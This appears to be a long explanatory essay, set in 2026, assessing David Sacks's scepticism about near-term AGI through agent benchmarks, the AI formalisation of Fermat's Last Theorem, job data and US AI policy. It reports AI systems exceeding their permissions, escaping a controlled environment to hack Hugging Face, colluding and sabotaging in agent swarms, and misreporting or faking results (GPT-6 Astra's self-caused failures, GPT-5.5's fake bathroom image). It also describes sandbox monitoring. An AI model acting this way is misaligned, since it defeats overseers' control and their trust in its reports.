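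Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

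Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected the delay to have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that it would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Both views could be right, because Anthropic may lose customers if its next model is six weeks late, but its researchers will keep looking for better methods, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

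A company can easily redirect its effort, as OpenAI did in August. After new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, the computing power OpenAI used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved most of the chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

A waiting period interferes with the loop more directly because it keeps a company from using its newest model to develop the next one. Lifland's group calculated that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout a take-off, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These estimates come from a model built on the assumption that AI will drive most of its own progress.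 The waiting periods could help test that assumption, because a company whose research hardly slowed without its newest model could not be relying on that model much.

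## Whether people must still direct and check AI

Sacks's doubts about automated researchers came from a more general belief that AI could not yet set its own objectives. In August 2025 he wrote that models were "still at zero" in this respect, and he inferred that people would keep their jobs because someone had to direct the models and check their work. But setting an objective can mean several things, and AI agents have progressed much further in some than in others.

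### Four kinds of autonomy

Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to raise more money this winter. The charity has chosen the ultimate goal, but the agent might choose a sub-goal, such as writing to everyone who stopped giving last year. It might then work for three weeks without another prompt. It might or might not notice that a tenth of its letters went to people who have died.

An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. A thermostat runs for years without prompting but never chooses a sub-goal, and a student may know that her answer is wrong but not know what to try next. An AI would also need different combinations of these abilities to qualify as AGI, to be seriously dangerous, or to replace an employee.

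| Ability | Does AGI need it? | Does danger need it? | Do employers need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having ultimate goals of its own | No | No, but it would make matters worse | No, and few would want it |
| Choosing sub-goals | Yes | Yes for loss of control, no for misuse by people | Yes, to replace a whole job |
| Working for long periods without prompting | Yes, for long projects | Not always, since one short action can do great harm | Often |
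| Knowing when the result is right | Yes | Yes for a deliberate takeover, no for an accident | Yes, unless they pay someone to check |

Sacks was nearly right about ultimate goals, because people still decide what agents are for. But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. A system could meet that standard without choosing its own purpose, just as an accountant does her job without deciding what her firm is for.

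An AI also doesn't need lasting goals of its own to be dangerous. The charity's agent could break into another charity's computers and copy its donor list just to raise the money it was told to raise. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's tests, though in a milder way. A model with lasting goals of its own would be worse, because it might resist an instruction to stop. Sacks also couldn't be sure that the figure was zero, since tests may not reveal a goal that a model has picked up in training.

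Groups of agents add another difficulty. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on swarms of Claude agents, which found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might combine into results nobody wanted. This could happen even if none of the agents had an ultimate goal of its own.

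### Prompting, checking and repeating in 2025

Sacks's description of how people used AI was accurate when he wrote it. Three days after his post, METR's *Research Update* (2025) described a test of AI agents on 18 problems from two open-source software projects. METR scored the agents' work both with automatic tests and by hand. It suspected that automatic scoring overstates how useful agents are. This might help explain why software developers in its earlier trial worked more slowly with AI, even though many of their tasks were about as long as those AI could complete in METR's own tests.

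Agents did even worse outside programming. That autumn, researchers used the Remote Labor Index to test them on projects from online freelance platforms. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, and GPT-5 earned $1,180. Some agents handed in corrupt or empty files, and others skipped parts of the instructions or did shoddy work. A client would have had to check every file and send most of them back, which is roughly the work Sacks said people would still have to do.

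### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A year later, one researcher and a few dozen agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project that mathematicians had expected to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This is laborious because proofs written for people leave out steps that readers can easily fill in, and a proof checker needs them all.

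The agents ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean, more than five times the length of the main library of formal mathematics they built on. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next. In one message Anthropic quoted, he wrote that one construction "sounds high priority".

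The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done and stopped working together. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and a shared graph showed the others which pieces were ready to prove. The agents proved 30,300 theorems this way and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, so very few of the sub-goals they chose were useless.

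In November Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that these agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or any steering from a researcher. They generated a third as much text as the first team, and their proof was one-seventh as long. One agent led, and the other 999 claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database.

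This hierarchy may have helped, because Anthropic's August paper on groups of agents found that they work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle to work as equals. The software also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left and encouraged it to keep going. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on research projects that summer had often given up too early.

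The second team still had a lot of help. Martin and colleagues gave it 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project. Both teams also followed a proof that people already understood. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, called the first result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

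That is a fair judgement of the project's mathematical content, but the project also shows how much agents can do on their own. People chose the goal and some of the larger sub-goals. The agents chose thousands of smaller ones and worked for days with little or no prompting. Sacks had expected people to keep directing and checking the work, but here they gave only a page of instructions, and a computer program, Lean, did most of the checking.

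People still supervised the agents' behavior, however. In the November run, each agent worked on its own virtual computer without internet access, a program examined every command before it ran, and a second program reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Lean, which checks whether proofs are valid, can't detect an agent trying to get out of its virtual computer.

Some commercial agents also start work without a request. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional piece about the software company Cognition, a Cognition employee says its agent Devin can watch a team's chat channel and step in when somebody mentions a problem. He expects nine in ten sessions to begin this way within a year or two, though his company sells Devin. People still have to tell Devin which channel to watch, but they don't have to write a prompt for each task.

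### Work that no program can check

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge every AI result against the work of a paid professional. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% when the test first appeared to 15.8% less than a year later. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026) later reported that Fable 5.2 had improved on a previous score of 17.9%.

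Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety also gave them better software, up to 24 hours for each project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. It added the critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the others, because it costs more to run.

Each model's success rate was flat or slightly higher on projects that took professionals longer, whereas in METR's programming tests models succeeded less often on longer tasks. Current models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe a piece of music. The ability to work for longer would therefore not be enough to make agents much more useful for this kind of work.

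Judging the results was a greater obstacle. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human ones and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched theirs. On newer models, the AI judge was less accurate, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the design in the right program and look around, which AI still does badly. The AI judge ranked the models in about the right order, so it was useful for comparing them but not for determining whether a client would accept the work.

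Progress has been faster in software. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code, a harder standard than passing automatic tests. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% using the most computing power it could, up from 32.4% for the previous version, according to 凤凰网. Maintainers would still reject about half of its work, but if each new version improved by that much, the prompting and checking that Sacks described might look very different after a year and a half.

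### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, which runs the index that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra jointly lead, also tested whether AI could replace its own employees. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, came up with the idea. In February 2026 he tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's web browser did part of this but got the footnotes wrong. Epoch AI reported that Ho gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do the whole task by the end of 2026, even if it worked very slowly, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

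In October Epoch AI expanded this into a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the results in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch AI graded their work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely leave the task to AI.

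In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement or learning a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information, whereas a human designer produced a simple one.

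GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a small experiment it ran on other models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do, without recognising that it had caused them. An employer who trusted this report would have been worse off than one with no report, because she would have believed something false about her models.

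Hong tested six models again in November, including the two new leaders. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. When the models compared their own work with better work by people, they rated their own higher. The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness, which limits how far one AI can take over checking another.

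As Hong and colleagues pointed out, the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the average scores don't mean that AI is 65% or 82% of the way to replacing the staff. A lawyer still has to read all of a lease that has four-fifths of its clauses right, because nobody knows in advance which fifth is wrong. If the lawyer would have taken ten hours to write the lease and now takes four to correct it, AI has saved her six hours but has not replaced her.

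The finding that no model passed any task also slightly understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now leave part of that work to AI. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always contain mostly tasks that AI cannot do. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and a company that processes invoices might get very different results.

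Still, the test is much stronger evidence for Sacks's view on checking than the Fermat project is against it. Fable 5.2 could help to formalise a famous theorem with almost no supervision because it got feedback from a program, thousands of times, on whether each step was right. Without such a program, it produced work that an employer would have to correct. Mollick reached a similar view from using the model. He found that its failures no longer came from simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a manager to spot.

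### The forecast about jobs

Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, which Sacks rejected in 2025, covers the years to 2030 and could still come true. But so far AI's effect on jobs has been much smaller and harder to identify than the one Amodei feared.

The clearest sign of an effect is in hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, so the shortfall is between 4 and 5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to companies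 not hiring rather than to layoffs.

The report's researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and many companies were returning to normal after hiring far more people than usual during the pandemic. The dates support this caution, because GPT-4, the best model available in April 2023, could complete only very short tasks by itself and is unlikely to have caused much of the early decline.

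Other figures from the report are more consistent with an effect of AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

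Edlich and Slok (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with Claude to divide 321 occupations into those that use AI heavily and those that don't, then compared how jobs and pay changed in the two groups between 2015 and 2025. This method is better than extending an old trend because a change that affects all occupations equally, such as a recession, cancels out. They found no detectable effect on employment.

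Edlich and Slok did find that real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations had fallen by 6.7% after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and the highest-paid showed no significant effect. One would expect a different pattern if AI were mainly replacing young professionals, and this one might have some other cause. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company. Their data end in 2025, before agents could do a week's programming, so their result is good evidence that AI had not eliminated many jobs by then, but it doesn't show whether AI has done so since.

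Surveys also suggest a small effect. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* that about a year ago, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% now say it did. Two-thirds saw little or no change. In *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, Hale (2026) describes a report that concluded AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment, which leaves room for it to be one of several.

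Together, these studies suggest that AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of some young graduates but has not yet had a large effect on total employment. Sacks's forecast has therefore held up so far. His reason for it is less convincing, because junior staff often do the middle part of a job, which he thought AI would take over. A senior lawyer may still decide what a client needs and check the final contract, but if agents can do the drafting in between, she needs fewer trainees. The division of labour Sacks described may therefore mainly protect experienced workers.

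### What employment can reveal about AGI

Sacks dismissed mass job loss and imminent AGI together, as if one depended on the other. But employment, rising or falling, is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Companies can cut jobs without AGI. Software that answers customers' questions well could eliminate thousands of call-centre jobs even if it could do nothing else. Companies can also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, even if it never does.

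High employment is no better as evidence that AGI is far away. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey by the accounting firm PwC, which found that only 53% of American employees use AI at work even a few times a year. If a company released AGI tomorrow, many employers would need years to reorganise their work around it, and some laws would require a person to sign off on the results. Cheaper work might also increase demand for it. If a contract cost a tenth as much, small businesses that now do without a lawyer might start to use one.

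Employment is also unlikely to give much warning. Hong and colleagues expect employers to hand over a task when AI can do it without correction, and not much before. If they are right, a model could go from meeting 65% of an employer's requirements to meeting 95% without changing the number of jobs much, and improvement over the last few percentage points could then affect a great many people at once.

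## What the government did with the argument, and what Sacks said later

Sacks helped write American AI policy, so his argument could influence the government even if it was mistaken. Yet his August 2025 post contains little policy. In the full text, reprinted in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building", praised competition because it "helps America win the AI race", and hoped that more American companies would release open-source models. He did not mention government approval of new models, state laws or chip exports.

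The administration's main policies also predated the post. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Three days later Trump issued his own order, which effectively ended the requirement, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The AI Action Plan came out two weeks before GPT-5. The new model's reception therefore can't have caused these policies, but Sacks's interpretation of it gave officials another reason to keep them.

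### Approval before release

Sacks opposed making companies get the government's permission before they release a model. During an argument with Amodei on X in August 2026, he warned against creating "a DMV for AI" (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026), comparing the agency he feared to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it was using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

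None of these reasons depends on when AGI will arrive. A three-month queue delays a slightly better chatbot and a superintelligence equally. But the benefit of checking a model before release depends on how much harm it could do. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks preferred to rely on market pressure and product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. But liability deters a company only from harm it could afford to pay for.

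Suppose a company would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model without further tests, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected cost to everyone is $20 billion, so the company ought to wait. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it makes money, on average, by taking the risk. If the worst possible disaster cost $500 billion, the company could pay the whole bill, and liability would give it the right incentive.

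These numbers are invented, but they show that Sacks's position holds only if no model will soon be able to cause a disaster too large for its maker to pay for. That could be false even if superintelligence is far off, because a model well short of superintelligence might still help somebody do enormous damage.

Kahn doubted that safety rules would destroy competition, and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food regulations. The comparison is imperfect, because a restaurant doesn't need a permit for each new dish, whereas an AI company might need approval for a new flagship model every two or three months. Kahn also noted that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted smaller companies or less capable models.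 Such exemptions would protect start-ups but would not shorten the wait for approval at the leading companies.

### State laws and chip exports

Sacks also wanted a single, light federal standard to replace state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that weakened those laws and said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Platformer wrote that officials had also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

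The case for a single standard does not depend on any view about superintelligence. A company that sells software in fifty states would rather follow one law than fifty, however capable the software is. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 might want a national standard even more, provided it was strict. A light standard is harder to justify without assuming that the danger is small or distant. The administration also moved against the state laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them, which in the meantime would mostly have reduced the rules companies faced rather than simplified them.

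Exporting chips and other AI technology to allies has little to do with the date of AGI either. The usual argument for it is that a country that builds its data centres with American chips is less likely to rely on Chinese ones. In the autumn 2025 interview, according to a16z's summary, Sacks and his hosts argued that America's long-term advantage depended on "enabling builders rather than slowing them down".

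Of all these policies, looser limits on chip sales to China relied most heavily on the belief that superintelligence was not near. Platformer described Sacks as a vocal supporter of loosening them. If superintelligence is twenty years away, the chips that a Chinese company buys this year will be scrap long before anyone builds it, but if it is two years away, the company might use those chips to build it first. Sacks had said in June 2025 that China was only three to six months behind, so a modest increase in its computing power could make a difference. Supporters of the sales can argue that a ban would encourage Chinese companies to make better chips of their own, but that would take years, and superintelligence might come sooner.

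### Whether GPT-5 gave officials false comfort

Critics worried that the belief had made officials complacent. Transformer wrote in August 2025 that the biggest consequence of GPT-5's botched launch might be that people like Sacks had "a false sense of security". It argued that GPT-4, o1 and o3 had done much to make governments take AI seriously, and that one disappointing release might have undone much of that.

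The dates weaken part of this criticism, since the administration had decided against regulation before GPT-5 came out, and Sacks had already called the people who were worried a "doomer cult" in June. Officials may still have missed a chance to prepare. When a dangerous model appeared about eight months after GPT-5, the White House had to work out a response within weeks.

### Donors and pessimism

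About a week after the Andreessen Horowitz interview came out in November 2025, Sacks attributed Americans' distrust of AI to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture. She calculated that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce "existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation. It replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also wanted AI's benefits.

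Sacks argued that the money had worked, citing a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. The two countries differ in too many ways to tell from the survey what caused the gap. Many of the donors belong to a charitable movement called effective altruism. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If he is right, the public's main fears are not the ones the donors paid to publicise.

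The donors might be right about the danger even if they had changed public opinion, just as Sacks might be right despite his investments.

Sacks cited the survey again on 21 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he warned that a "fit of pessimism" could lead Americans to regulate AI too heavily. Bove quoted him as saying that the country might lose the AI race with "1,200 different AI laws in the states". But the United States had not yet lost its lead. American companies built every model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index between August 2025 and November 2026.

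*In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* credits the hosts of *All-In*, Sacks's podcast, with repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI is real, although it dismisses many of their attacks on worried people as nonsense. If Sacks shares that view of the risk, he disagrees with his opponents about how soon the danger might come and what to do about it.

### Mythos and the return of government review

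Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026. That spring Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Mythos, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave about 50 companies access to a preview. When it proposed raising the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, Platformer reported. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products because the Pentagon had recently declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. Other officials were trying to get Mythos into more government agencies.

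In early May the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group of officials and technology executives to design a way to examine new models before release. The options included a formal government review, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials preferred a weaker system in which the government would see each model first but could not block it. A White House official called talk of possible executive orders speculation. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their powerful models.

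The testing body was the former US AI Safety Institute. The administration had dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. A writer at Platformer, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, remarked that the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies.

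Mythos did not prove Sacks wrong about AGI, because a model can have a dangerous specialised ability without being generally intelligent. Mythos could have had the same effect on Washington if it had been hopeless at everything except software. These events therefore test his policy more directly than his forecast. The policy assumed that companies could release their models first and deal with any harm afterwards. In this case the company itself decided that it couldn't, and an administration that had come to office opposed to safety reviews agreed.

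Sacks's observation that the leading companies were close together held up well. Axios reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic's restraint gave the people who defend computer systems a few weeks, or perhaps a little longer, before a rival had an equally capable model. One could conclude, as Sacks might, that there is little point in one company holding back, or that only a rule covering all the companies would work, which is the kind of rule he opposes.

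### The restrictions of June 2026

In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said this effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually cover other companies. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

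Sacks was no longer involved in day-to-day policy, and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios named Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, as the person carrying on their work inside the White House, including the campaign to override state laws. Sacks objected publicly on X, writing that Trump had declared a year earlier that America would win the AI race by being "pro-innovation". He added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

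In the part of the post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks argued that restrictions would help China, not that the models were harmless or that AGI was far away. Whether he was right depends partly on how far behind Chinese companies were. Axios reported that, in two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. If so, keeping an American model off the market would do little to protect anyone. But that October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in the same field. A lead of that size would give software companies time to fix many weaknesses before attackers could find them with a model nobody controls.

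The restrictions also conflicted with the policy of getting allies to rely on American AI. According to a *Financial Times* report that Kahn summarised, the British government began to assess how losing access to the best models would affect the country's economy and security, partly because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5. The restrictions gave British ministers a reason to pay for a home-grown alternative to American models.

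Many people in the industry objected more to how the government made decisions than to its involvement. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that companies might train their models to do well on whatever tests the government chose.

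Some critics feared that officials would use a licensing system for censorship, by refusing to approve models they considered "woke", or to extract favours from companies. Sacks had warned in August 2025 about an alliance of corporate and state power. This part of his case is stronger if AI is very powerful, because a government that decides who may use it has more to withhold. The June restrictions show how quickly officials could acquire that power, but not that they used it for censorship.

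### Sacks tells the companies to slow down themselves

In July some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. Sacks could point to this as a company correcting itself without a regulator, though a regulator might reply that the correction came after the break-in. Liability also handles this sort of case well, because the victim was easy to identify and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage.

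By September Amodei and Altman were both talking about slowing down, or "pacing the frontier". According to Constantin, Sacks wrote that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. But he said the companies should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and should stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability.

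In the close race that Sacks had described, neither Amodei nor Altman could pause alone without falling behind. An agreement would solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Sacks evidently thought the law did not prevent a genuine safety agreement. If so, the companies had no excuse for not making one, unless their lawyers were right to be nervous. In that case, he was telling them to make an agreement while refusing them the legal protection to do it. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without an agreement or a waiver.

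Sacks's advice is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June. A slowdown by the two leading American companies would help China about as much as a government restriction of the same length. He may have thought the companies would never slow down and wanted to expose that. He could also argue that a voluntary slowdown would leave Google, Meta and xAI free to continue and give the government no new powers.

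He also questioned the independence of METR, which was then in the middle of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic later cut parts of METR's report, which gave readers some reason to share his doubt.

The same month, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," and suggested that people exaggerated the danger of AI harming them. The CBS News headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, sums up his position on who should act.

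### The September accord

Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House on 29 September, amid calls for a slowdown over safety. The same day, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

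Sacks got much of what he wanted. The commitments are voluntary, and he had always said developers were responsible for making their products safe. But outside auditors and common standards go further than relying on lawsuits and customers, and the administration had shown in June that it would restrict a model if it was worried enough.

The accord's name uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term this way, without changing the legal definition. The term would cover even a program that sorts a department's post, so the accord's name is not evidence of a dramatic change of mind about superintelligence. Sacks had complained in 2025 that nobody was clear about what AGI meant, and the government has now made the related term "superintelligence" much vaguer.

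### No new date for AGI

Sacks did not return to his claim that the doomers had been wrong, or say when he expected AGI, in any of these later statements as the press reported them. In August 2025 he had argued that a runaway superintelligence was not coming, and that having several strong companies protected against concentrated power. By August 2026 he was relying mainly on the second point, which even someone who expected AGI the following year could accept. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

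Amodei also says he is worried about unaccountable power. According to Castro, Amodei wrote in November that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He and Sacks disagree about whether a regulator would provide democratic control or become another centre of power, and neither man's position depends on when AGI arrives.

Sacks came closest to revisiting his forecast in September, when he told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence. Taken literally, the advice implies that they might otherwise be able to build it, which is hard to reconcile with his calling such fears overhyped a year earlier. But he was answering people who thought they were close to building it, and he may have accepted their assumption only for the sake of argument.
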